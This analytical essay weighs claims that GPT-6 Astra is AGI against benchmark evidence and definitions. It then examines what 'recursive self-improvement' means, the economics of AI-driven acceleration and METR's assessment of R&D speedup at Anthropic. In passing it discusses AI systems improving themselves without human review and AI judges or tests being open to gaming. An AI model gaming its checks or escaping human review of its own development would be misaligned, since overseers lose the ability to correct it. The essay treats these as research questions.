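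Comparisons between models are fair only when the models use the same harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from a different harness, called Standard. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

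It is less clear which score better measures general intelligence. ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. OpenAI replies that its models train with their reasoning retained and that its products work the same way. People also keep their train of thought, so the higher score seems a reasonable measure of what the whole system can do, as long as it isn't used to compare Astra with a model that lacked the same help. The lower score, 62.7%, may be better than it looks, since OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. This comparison is rough because Astra's score comes from a different, semi-private set.

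On 96% of levels, Astra, running in the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games. The foundation calls the result a major milestone but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games cover a small part of that, because they have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. Treating a perfect score as proof of AGI would also mean that Astra was not the first to achieve it. The Next Web reports that a harness built by Nvidia took an older model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from 30.2% to clearing every level.

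### Astra against the other proposed tests

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950 and found that none is generally accepted. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* explains that the Society separated direct tests of Astra from results for earlier systems, from estimates, and from abilities for which it found no comparable test. The table covers seven of the tests the Society reviewed, with evidence from the Society and from other published results.

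| Test | What a machine must do | Evidence about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's Imitation Game | Pass for a person in typed conversation | Results from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't account for through its design | Results from earlier GPT models |
| Human intelligence tests | Match people across many mental abilities | The published ten-domain scores are for GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
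| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| Nilsson's Employment Test | Do the jobs that people do for pay | Indirect: 59.3% on office tasks, 41.4% on automating workflows |
| Wozniak's Coffee Test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen | Indirect at best: the main published results are for work on a computer |
| Marcus-Brundage tasks | Complete at least eight of ten set tasks | Marcus knew of no success by any AI when Astra came out |

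Most of the gaps in the table are missing tests rather than failures. Astra improves on its predecessors, so it will probably do at least as well as they did at typed conversation, but there is no direct result showing whether it has passed. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof still awaits independent scrutiny. A more capable internal model produced it, and Astra helped to formalise and check it, so the Society doesn't count the discovery as something Astra can do.

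We also can't tell from Astra's score of 59.3% on office tasks whether it meets the definition in OpenAI's charter unless we know what a competent office worker would score. Astra can fill in forms, update records and build a website largely on its own, so it is closer to the charter's "highly autonomous" than earlier models were. But the published scores don't show that an employer would prefer it to a human worker for most jobs.

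Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, drew up the ten tasks in the last row for a bet at the end of 2024. They agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. In notes reposted as *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that he would like to see how Astra did on the tasks. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of them look more like superintelligence than AGI, and accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, since he had already helped write the ten-domain definition. The objection would be stronger if Astra had already met that definition, but nobody has published Astra's score on it.

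Forrester, a research and advisory firm, concluded that AGI has arrived, based on Astra's learning, collaboration and tool-building. According to Diario TI, Forrester's analysts also found that Astra collaborated unreliably and learned only within a single session, and they assumed it would be closely supervised. A critic could accept all of these findings and still conclude that Astra is not yet AGI. The AGI Society looked at much the same system and concluded that the published evidence doesn't support the claim of AGI.

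### The case that AGI is already here

The best arguments for "yes" rest on the abilities of language models in general, not on Astra. In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig said that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser explains that a language model, like a chess program, trains on one task, but its task of predicting the next word requires broad learning. To continue a physics lecture, a recipe and a family quarrel equally well, a program has to learn grammar and a good deal about the world. Agüera y Arcas calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader capacity. A model can also use other programs for tasks it does poorly.

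Human brains seem to count against this. Some people who lose the ability to speak or understand words after an injury can still do mathematics, play chess or compose music, so much of human thought is separate from language. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation. This is a fair answer, because a machine need not have the same parts as a brain, but it supports only a claim about breadth.

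In the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that AI has also reached a human level of intelligence. They start from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. This requires breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within them. Their evidence includes a Turing test in March 2025 in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the actual humans as human. Language models have also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, helped mathematicians prove theorems, and generated scientific hypotheses that later experiments supported.

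The strongest form of this argument is that people and machines should be judged by the same standard. Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence, in different degrees. A person who can't draw or do algebra still has it, so a few weaknesses shouldn't disqualify a machine. They also object to sceptics who respond to each success by predicting failure at something slightly harder, which they call "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". Some critics do argue this way, but the objection doesn't apply to a critic who named a requirement in advance and still finds it unmet.

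The philosopher Feser, in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), rejects the whole approach. He says the definition is circular if "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence". He also thinks it is too broad, because a mere imitation of intelligence would satisfy it, as fool's gold would satisfy a definition of gold as a yellow metal. In his view, intelligence means forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. He compares computers to stage magicians because they respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning, and we know that even a very good trick isn't magic because we know what kind of method produced it.

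The charge of circularity is the weaker part of Feser's argument, because Chen and colleagues list the fields they have in mind. The magician comparison is also limited, because a magician only appears to saw a woman in half, whereas a program that produces a valid proof really has produced one. Feser can answer that the program doesn't understand the proof, and no test score would refute him. He could consistently deny that a system was intelligent even if it did every job in an economy. But this makes his argument irrelevant to definitions that concern only what a system can do, including those in OpenAI's charter and "Levels of AGI".

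*Turing cycles* (2026), another philosophical reply, points out that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The change matters because a mediocre student has general intelligence in the ordinary sense, while many people use "AGI" to mean something that could replace most of the workforce.

### The case that it is not

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, answer Chen and colleagues on different grounds. Like Chollet, they think a high score is poor evidence of generality, and they add that developers often train systems on the tests themselves or on very similar material. They also argue that the same answer can come from different processes. In one study they describe, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable. But when the evidence was limited or conflicting, people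 tended to withhold judgment and the models gave confident verdicts. This difference appears in behaviour, so it would matter even to someone who doesn't care how a machine works inside.

They wrote before the release of Astra, whose results on ARC-AGI-3 weaken part of their case. Familiarity with similar questions is less likely to explain success at games whose rules the player has to discover. Their economic evidence is also weak. They cite small predicted gains in productivity and the small share of firms that report meaningful returns, but slow adoption could produce the same figures even if the technology were very capable. Four other objections apply more directly to current systems.

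One gap is that these systems don't keep learning after release. Astra learned games within a session, but Forrester's analysts, who do call it AGI, found no learning beyond the session. A harness can store notes for later. People with amnesia are still intelligent, but few of them could do most jobs, so this gap counts heavily against Astra under an economic definition of AGI.

Another objection is that current models need too much data, since they train on a large part of the internet. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less and would still learn and reason better. Astra's efficient use of moves on ARC-AGI-3 does not settle this objection, because that measure counts only its experience inside each game and leaves out everything it learned beforehand. Bach's standard is also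 demanding, since it requires a system to surpass people rather than match them.

Reliability is harder to judge because the figures differ so much. OpenAI's launch page listed Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, as 4.2%. The figure on the page then changed to 2% and back, according to The Next Web. On a knowledge test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the rate was 51%, down from 92%. The two tests measure different things, so the figures don't contradict each other, but neither measures how often Astra would make things up at work. Two Stanford researchers found "barely any details" of OpenAI's test in its documentation.

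The last objection is that Astra lacks originality. Goertzel, who has used it, says it has no creative spark and only does things he could do himself, though it does them faster. This concedes a great deal, since he has spent decades in AI research. He presumably means the work he has given it, not everything he can do. A machine that did everything he can do, faster, would easily match a well-educated adult, so the dispute depends on how much he can do beyond that work.

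### Disagreements about facts and about the word

Some of these disputes would end if everyone had a complete record of what Astra can and can't do, including how often it invents facts, what it retains from one week to the next, and how many of Marcus and Brundage's tasks it completes. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Anyone with access to the model can test this prediction by looking for examples.

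Disputes of this kind do get settled. Before Astra, Todd argued that AGI had not arrived and wrote that the leading models couldn't even beat Pokémon, a children's video game. By July, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had finished one of the Pokémon games using only the images on the screen. Todd's list of shortcomings also included managing projects that take more than a couple of days, navigating visually and dealing with people who are trying to cheat the system. Those abilities need new tests, and his "no" from early 2026 can't simply be applied to Astra.

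Even a complete record of Astra's abilities wouldn't settle the disagreement between Agüera y Arcas and Goertzel, because Goertzel requires creativity as well as breadth. It also wouldn't settle whether the memory in a harness belongs to the machine or is outside help. ARC Prize publishes both scores, which is more useful than choosing one. Feser disagrees with Chen and colleagues about what intelligence is, not only about which word to use, and more test results wouldn't resolve that either.

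Quattrociocchi and colleagues also claim that recent writers have weakened what AGI first meant. The early definitions did emphasise learning to solve new problems, but Goertzel and Pennachin's own definition was loose, so there was never a precise original standard to weaken.

The choice of definition still matters. Todd prefers a human-level definition because it marks the point at which AI stops being a productivity tool and becomes more like an additional supply of workers. He fears that if people call today's systems AGI, they will conclude that AGI is nothing special and be unprepared for what comes later.

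The date of AGI's arrival also depends on the definition. If AGI requires only breadth, Astra qualifies, but so did the language models of 2023, so AGI arrived before September 2026. Astra could in principle be the first system to qualify under OpenAI's charter or the ten-domain score, but nobody has published results showing that it does.

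## What counts as recursive self-improvement?

The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that leading AI companies define recursive self-improvement (RSI) differently (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Los Angeles Times). Some use the phrase for any feedback from AI into the improvement of AI models, while others reserve it for AI that does the improving entirely on its own. A 2026 note by two researchers at METR, which tests AI systems, adds a third meaning: feedback strong enough to make the rate of growth keep rising. The note avoids RSI as a technical term because the conflicting definitions have caused so much confusion.

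The dispute over AGI was mostly about how much a system must be able to do. With RSI, people disagree about how much of the work of building AI a system must take over, and about whether progress has to speed up as a result. The meanings in use run roughly from weak to strong:

| Meaning | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AI contributes | Supplies some of the code, data or ideas for a new model | Everything else |
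| AI does assigned research | Completes research tasks that people define | Choose the tasks and judge the results |
| AI runs supervised research | Plans and carries out most of the research | Set broad goals, check the work and can stop it |
| AI builds its successor alone | Does the whole job of designing and developing the next model | Nothing essential |
| Self-sustaining loop | Improves AI in such a way that each gain speeds up the next | Possibly a lot, but progress speeds up without more people or chips |

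### What the companies mean by it

In the weakest sense, recursive self-improvement (RSI) has been happening for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. He is right, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that if RSI means only that a technology contributes to its own improvement, nearly every technology in history would qualify. Blacksmiths, for example, have used hammers to make better hammers.

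Elon Musk's statements about Grok, the model made by his company xAI, are hard to match to one meaning of recursive self-improvement. He said in March 2026 that "every successive model is built by the one before it", which sounds like AI building its successor alone. But he also said that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" and that the process was not yet fully automated. He thought full automation might come by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027. That forecast belongs near the strong end of the scale, but his description of the present could fit any of the weaker meanings.

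OpenAI has two targets that are easier to classify, both announced by Sam Altman in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The first is an "automated research intern", which OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had achieved. It does assigned research, carrying out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also sets a target date of March 2028 for the second, an "automated AI researcher". Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. This would be at least supervised research, but "less" supervision could mean anything from a weekly meeting to almost none.

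Anthropic's definition sets a higher bar because it requires an AI to develop its own successor fully autonomously. Favaro and Clark give this definition in Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, where they write that such a system is not inevitable and describe the company's history in stages. At first people wrote all the code, then they copied snippets from chatbots, and now agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Only the final stage, "closing the loop", which they date "20XX?", would count as RSI.

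Anthropic later said that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development on models. The company uses "leads" to mean that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Since a person still supplies the prompt, much of this work may be closer to doing assigned research than to running a research programme.

OpenAI treats RSI as a matter of degree. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes OpenAI's goal as progress towards RSI, with AI helping to develop AI while people still set priorities and assess results. OpenAI has said that it sees "early signs" of RSI in today's systems but doesn't yet know how to reach "full RSI" safely. Anthropic expects a period in which AI does much of the development work while people choose directions and judge results, but it lists this as a separate scenario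 from full RSI. OpenAI could therefore describe a laboratory as showing early RSI when Anthropic would describe an almost identical one as not having RSI yet.

### The term spreads to start-ups

TechCrunch's *RSI is the new AGI*, published in May 2026, reported that two start-ups had taken the name "Recursive" and that many more had put RSI in their plans. One of them, Recursive Superintelligence, uses the term in a strong sense. Its co-founder Richard Socher wants to automate the whole process of thinking up, carrying out and validating research ideas. The company raised more than $650 million within a few months, according to Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*

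Other projects in the TechCrunch report are more modest. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Anthropic, built a system in which groups of AI agents make small improvements to the training of a language model about the size of GPT-2, a model from 2019. He said this was not yet ground-breaking research. Doris Xin, the founder of Disarray, entered a self-trained agent in a machine-learning competition, where it won 28 medals. She argues that "given infinite compute and infinite time horizon, we are already there", but computing power and time are two of the things most likely to limit the process.

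Helen Toner, who directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, told TechCrunch that using AI tools for AI research is not enough. She said the classic definition requires that "there are no humans needed". Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, called progress a continuum but said that RSI, as people describe it, wasn't quite here. By September the abbreviation was familiar enough that OpenAI didn't spell it out in the post announcing the research intern, which led the software developer Simon Willison (2026) to suggest that RSI was "their new AGI".

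### What is the "self"?

The system that improves itself could be a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the harness (the software around the model), or the whole company, including its staff and chips. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) first divides research on the subject into work on the model and work on the software around it.

The STaR method changes a model's weights. The model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems, a program keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers, and the model trains on it. Then the cycle repeats. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent, changes its harness instead. It rewrites its own code, tests the new versions on programming problems and keeps an archive of them. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change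 would help. Schlak explains that such proofs are very hard to construct, so the newer system relies on tests.

In both cases a system modifies itself. Claude's work on the next Claude is different, because the company trains a new model and leaves the existing one unchanged. The improvement is in the company's line of models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that this can still be recursive improvement. The process can run through AI agents, people, automated tests and computing equipment, as long as the gains from one cycle increase the capacity to make further gains. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and tests programs, fits this description. It found faster ways to multiply matrices and better ways to schedule work in data centres, and Google used these discoveries in the infrastructure it uses to develop AI.

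If the broad sense of RSI treats a company as the "self", then selling a model and buying chips with the revenue is also self-improvement, just as a bakery improves itself by spending its profits on a better oven. That loop matters for forecasting, but it doesn't show that AI can do research. Anyone who uses RSI in this sense should say how much of the improvement comes from AI's work and how much from money and staff.

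It also matters what the system gets better at. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) says that Yudkowsky's original idea required a growing capacity to improve, not just better performance at a task. Under the definition in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a system must help to modify itself, keep the changes, and use the revised version for later work and further improvement. A chatbot that corrects a draft and then forgets the correction would not qualify. But the definition requires only that the system "participates", so people may still do most of the work.

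Some recent uses of the term are very different from Yudkowsky's. *CARE* (2026) applies "recursive self-improvement" to a customer-service agent. The system automatically reviews its past conversations, works out what caused its errors and trains on the results, but each new version must pass an evaluation before it reaches customers. An agent that gets better at customer service this way does not obviously get better at improving itself.

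### What replaces human judgment?

A system can't improve itself unless something tells it which changes are improvements. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and concluded that every self-improvement loop rests on a claim that some signal can stand in for human judgment. They rank the signals by reliability:

| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
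|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | A program that checks every step of a proof | Works only where people can state the goal precisely |
| Results of running code | Software tests or a measured speed | Code can pass the tests and still be wrong |
| A trained judge | Another AI model that grades an answer | Limited by the judge's own ability, and open to gaming |
| The model's own assessment | How confident the model is in its answer | Repeats the model's own blind spots |

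Across the papers, the systems that improved most tended to use signals near the top of the ranking. The survey also describes an experiment at the bottom of the ranking, in which researchers had models from three companies criticise and revise their own work for ten rounds without any outside check. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, as the models increasingly reworded what they already had. After a single verification step in the third round, they began adding new information again. Chen, Wang and Qu call their ranking a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. One person classified the papers, and the survey could cover only what AI companies chose to publish, so it may miss the most advanced work.

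The survey also classifies self-improvement by who validates a change. In a "human-in-the-loop" system, a person reviews every change. In a "human-on-the-loop" system, the validation signal is automatic, but people audit the outcomes and decide what to release. A "closed loop" has no human review. Nearly all the work in the survey is human-on-the-loop and improves a system against a fixed outside standard, which the survey calls "bounded self-refinement". It reserves "open-ended" RSI for systems that also change the standard or the improvement mechanism.

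A-Evolve-Training is the published system that comes closest to building a successor on its own. Over several weeks, it ran four rounds of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, on a model with 30 billion weights. It proposed changes to the data and methods, launched the training runs, read the results and decided what to keep, all without human intervention. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87. Partway through, it detected that its internal measure of progress no longer matched results on the outside test and changed its search in response. This is impressive because a system that can't detect a bad measure will keep optimising the wrong thing. But people had chosen the objective and the range of changes it could consider.

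Choosing objectives is the hardest part to automate, since no test suite can establish that a research question is worth asking. In one benchmark in the survey, twelve leading models judged 1,099 research proposals and consistently overestimated how sound they were. Scoring models on judging existing proposals is still easier than scoring them on coming up with worthwhile questions or noticing that an old one no longer matters. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that verification is the real gap on the way to autonomy. Anthropic similarly says its staff are still better than Claude at some tasks, including choosing problems and deciding which results to trust.

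### Autonomy does not guarantee acceleration

The scale above puts the self-sustaining loop after an AI that builds its successor alone, but the loop concerns whether progress speeds up (acceleration) rather than how much of the work people do (autonomy).

Ajeya Cotra's milestones, which Cunningham quotes, measure autonomy by what would happen if people left. At "adequacy", machines can only just manage alone. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing all the people would. At "supremacy", removing the people would raise output. Cotra expects parity in AI research to speed up progress enormously, but that is a forecast, not part of the definition.

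Cunningham and colleagues separately define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI is enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. People can still work in the laboratory, but their number doesn't have to grow.

The paper begins with a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Let L be the amount of research labour, and let Ȧ be the rate at which A increases. A common form of the model is:

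Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ measures the return to extra research. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of improvement by about 52%, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly further proportional gains get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

Ȧ/A = L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is positive and the number of researchers is fixed, growth slows as A rises. Studies have found this pattern in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has therefore required more and more research.

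Suppose that AI does all the research, and that research labour rises in proportion to A because better algorithms make the AI researchers more productive. Cunningham and colleagues do not make this simplification, but it follows easily from their formula. Replacing L with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up as A rises only if λ is larger than β. The table sets β to 1 and assumes that the first doubling of A takes 12 months.

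| λ | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12, 15.8, 20.9, 27.6, 36.4 | Each takes about 32% longer than the last |
| 1.0 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9, 6.9 | Each takes about 13% less time than the last |

All three cases are fully autonomous, since no person does any research, but only the last is a self-sustaining acceleration. Its doubling times shrink so steadily that infinitely many of them would fit into about 93 months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth like this, which reaches infinity in a finite time. Any real system would run into physical limits first, but a modest difference in λ still determines whether growth speeds up or slows down. In the first case, an AI could meet Anthropic's definition of RSI while progress was slowing down.

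Progress in algorithms could also accelerate by itself at a company where the same thousand people approve every experiment. The paper's main model keeps the number of human researchers fixed and adds AI capabilities, C, as another input to research. Better algorithms raise capabilities, which in turn help researchers find better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1% rise in the level of algorithms, A, through all its effects combined, raises the rate at which A increases, Ȧ, by more than 1%.

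In practice those people might become a bottleneck. Anthropic reports that human code review already limits how fast it can work, now that Claude writes so much of the code. So autonomy may help sustain acceleration, but neither implies the other.

Fast progress does not prove acceleration either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number like the one epidemiologists use to tell whether an outbreak will grow. If the number is above 1, the effects of each improvement build up over successive development cycles. This could begin before anyone noticed faster progress, and it is not tied to a particular level of capability. Progress could also be fast when the number is below 1, for example if companies were buying many more chips.

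### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, so the return to research (λ/β in the formula above) is about 1. Their figures imply that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds roughly 4.5 points to a model's score. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%, because doubling efficiency would then make AI useful enough to double the research effort.

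The actual figure since the launch of coding agents has been around 9%, based on a reported productivity gain at Anthropic that the economists think is probably too high. On that estimate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by a little under half, which is not enough. But the inputs are very uncertain, and the economists say they have almost no direct evidence on how much a more capable model adds to research. They also think the return has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

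Even a loop that passed the threshold might stay above it only for a while. Suppose training a model involves two processes that take 50 hours each, and AI can speed up only one of them. Doubling the speed of that process cuts the total from 100 hours to 75, and doubling it again cuts the total to 62.5, but no further speedup can bring it below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". Shortages of data, or of computing power for experiments, could also end an acceleration, although METR's researchers do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming.

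An acceleration could also be narrow. The loop requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, work that computers can often check automatically, but not at teaching a class, negotiating a contract or running a business. A self-sustaining loop could therefore operate for some time in a system that fails most definitions of AGI.

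## Does faster AI research show that AI is improving itself?

Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged, or accepted into its shared codebase, in May 2026. For that code to speed up AI research, it has to become finished work, the work has to produce research results, and the results have to make the next model better or bring it sooner. Even if all of that happens, people may still be choosing every problem and judging every result, in which case AI is speeding up the research but not building its successor alone.

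Gains can shrink at each of these steps, so a large gain at the first step is weak evidence of a large gain at the last.

### From code to finished work

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's leaders say the share is above 90% if they count scripts and experimental code. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's average developer produced eight times as much code as before coding agents.

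The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how fast the work gets done. An engineer who no longer types code still has to describe what she wants and check the result. If that takes as long as typing did, AI could write all the code without saving her any time. The eightfold rise is better evidence, but Anthropic itself thinks it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, explained one reason on LessWrong. Suppose an engineer spends half her week writing code and the other half deciding what to build and checking whether it works. If AI wrote all her code instantly, she could spend the whole week deciding and checking, and finish twice as many projects. If each project needed as much code as before, she would produce twice as much code, and no improvement in the AI could raise that further. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that projects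 now contain more code, or that engineers are writing code that wasn't worth the effort before. One commenter on Kwa's post suggested that teams can now test more product ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling.

Researchers outside the AI companies have found smaller increases. In a study of 802 developers, He et al. found that pull requests rose to 2.09 times their baseline. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that other people review before merging. Pull requests are closer to finished work than lines of code are, but reviewers can still reject them. METR reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing pull requests that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems.

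Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

An AI laboratory might lose less between coding and finished work than these developers did. Code for an experiment may need to run only once, and nobody has to maintain it or persuade the public to download it. But data from inside the laboratories also suggest that AI does much worse on real tasks than on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how often AI succeeds at tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a person would take. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam had already raised the OpenAI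 figure to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests.

Naam blames the gap on benchmarks, which favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. His figures are a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of how well AI does everyday work. They are weaker evidence that AI is of little use to researchers, because an agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if a person can spot the failures quickly and try again.

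### From finished work to research

People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work, so researchers' own estimates may be wrong. In a randomised trial in 2025, METR assigned experienced open-source developers to do some tasks with AI tools and others without them. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so we can't infer much about current tools from the 19% figure. The developers' misjudgement is a better reason to be cautious about such estimates, since newer tools don't make their users better at estimating.

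Anthropic surveyed 130 employees in March 2026, and their median estimate was that a model called Mythos Preview raised their output fourfold. The company thought the real figure was a bit lower. METR (2026) had little confidence in an earlier staff survey cited in Anthropic's February risk report. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the answers were little help in judging the overall level of risk.

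Research can also speed up more than it gains in value. If a researcher runs ten experiments in the time that one used to take, but nine of them test ideas she would once have dismissed after a minute's thought, her research has not become ten times as valuable. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in its own survey, while warning that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

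Still, some ideas that people would once have dismissed turn out to be good. Rodriguez, who presents a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, quotes an Anthropic researcher who said that the company was finding very promising directions only because people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see what worked. When experiments take little effort, running more of them may make up for some bad judgment about which ones to run.

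By October 2026, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This was double what they had reported a few months earlier for the model Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figure came from interviews and informal polls on Slack. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because a gain in one person's productivity is not the same as a gain for the company, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

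Even if everyone answered accurately, the company's research might be going far less than 12 times as fast. Suppose a project takes 12 weeks, with six weeks of work by people and six weeks of waiting for training runs on shared chips. If AI makes the people 12 times as fast, their work takes half a week, but the waiting still takes six weeks. The project then takes six and a half weeks, which is less than twice as fast as before.

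### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Another way to tell whether research is speeding up is to measure how quickly the models improve, rather than how busy the researchers are. The most thorough attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They examined test scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, staff numbers and the efficiency of algorithms, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it thought too sensitive.

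METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded from all the evidence they saw that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, the kind that a computer or another model can grade. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

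METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more of it every year, but it was already doing so before the acceleration. METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its research, but said this share was very uncertain.

The 80% is a share of the increase, so its importance depends on the size of the increase. If the pace has doubled, the simplest reading is that without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, and that AI adds the other 0.8. If the pace is only 1.3 times what it was, the same share means AI adds about a quarter of the old pace.

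According to Rodriguez, part of the evidence for this share is timing. The scores began to climb faster around October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. A burst of hiring, a new supply of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR did not think any of these could explain why it lasted. Researchers at Anthropic also said AI had greatly sped up work in their own areas.

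Most of the remaining evidence is secret. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgment far more than it should on a question this important. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with full access might not reach the same conclusion.

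Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, though he said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish "in the coming weeks" its own analysis of how fast it is progressing.

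McCandlish's reason is plausible, since a recipe for faster research would be valuable to competitors. But a company would also have ordinary business reasons to keep that recipe from them, and outsiders can't tell which parts of the report were really dangerous to publish. Naam, who finds the secrecy irresponsible, points out that OpenAI has released detailed figures on how AI performs in its own research.

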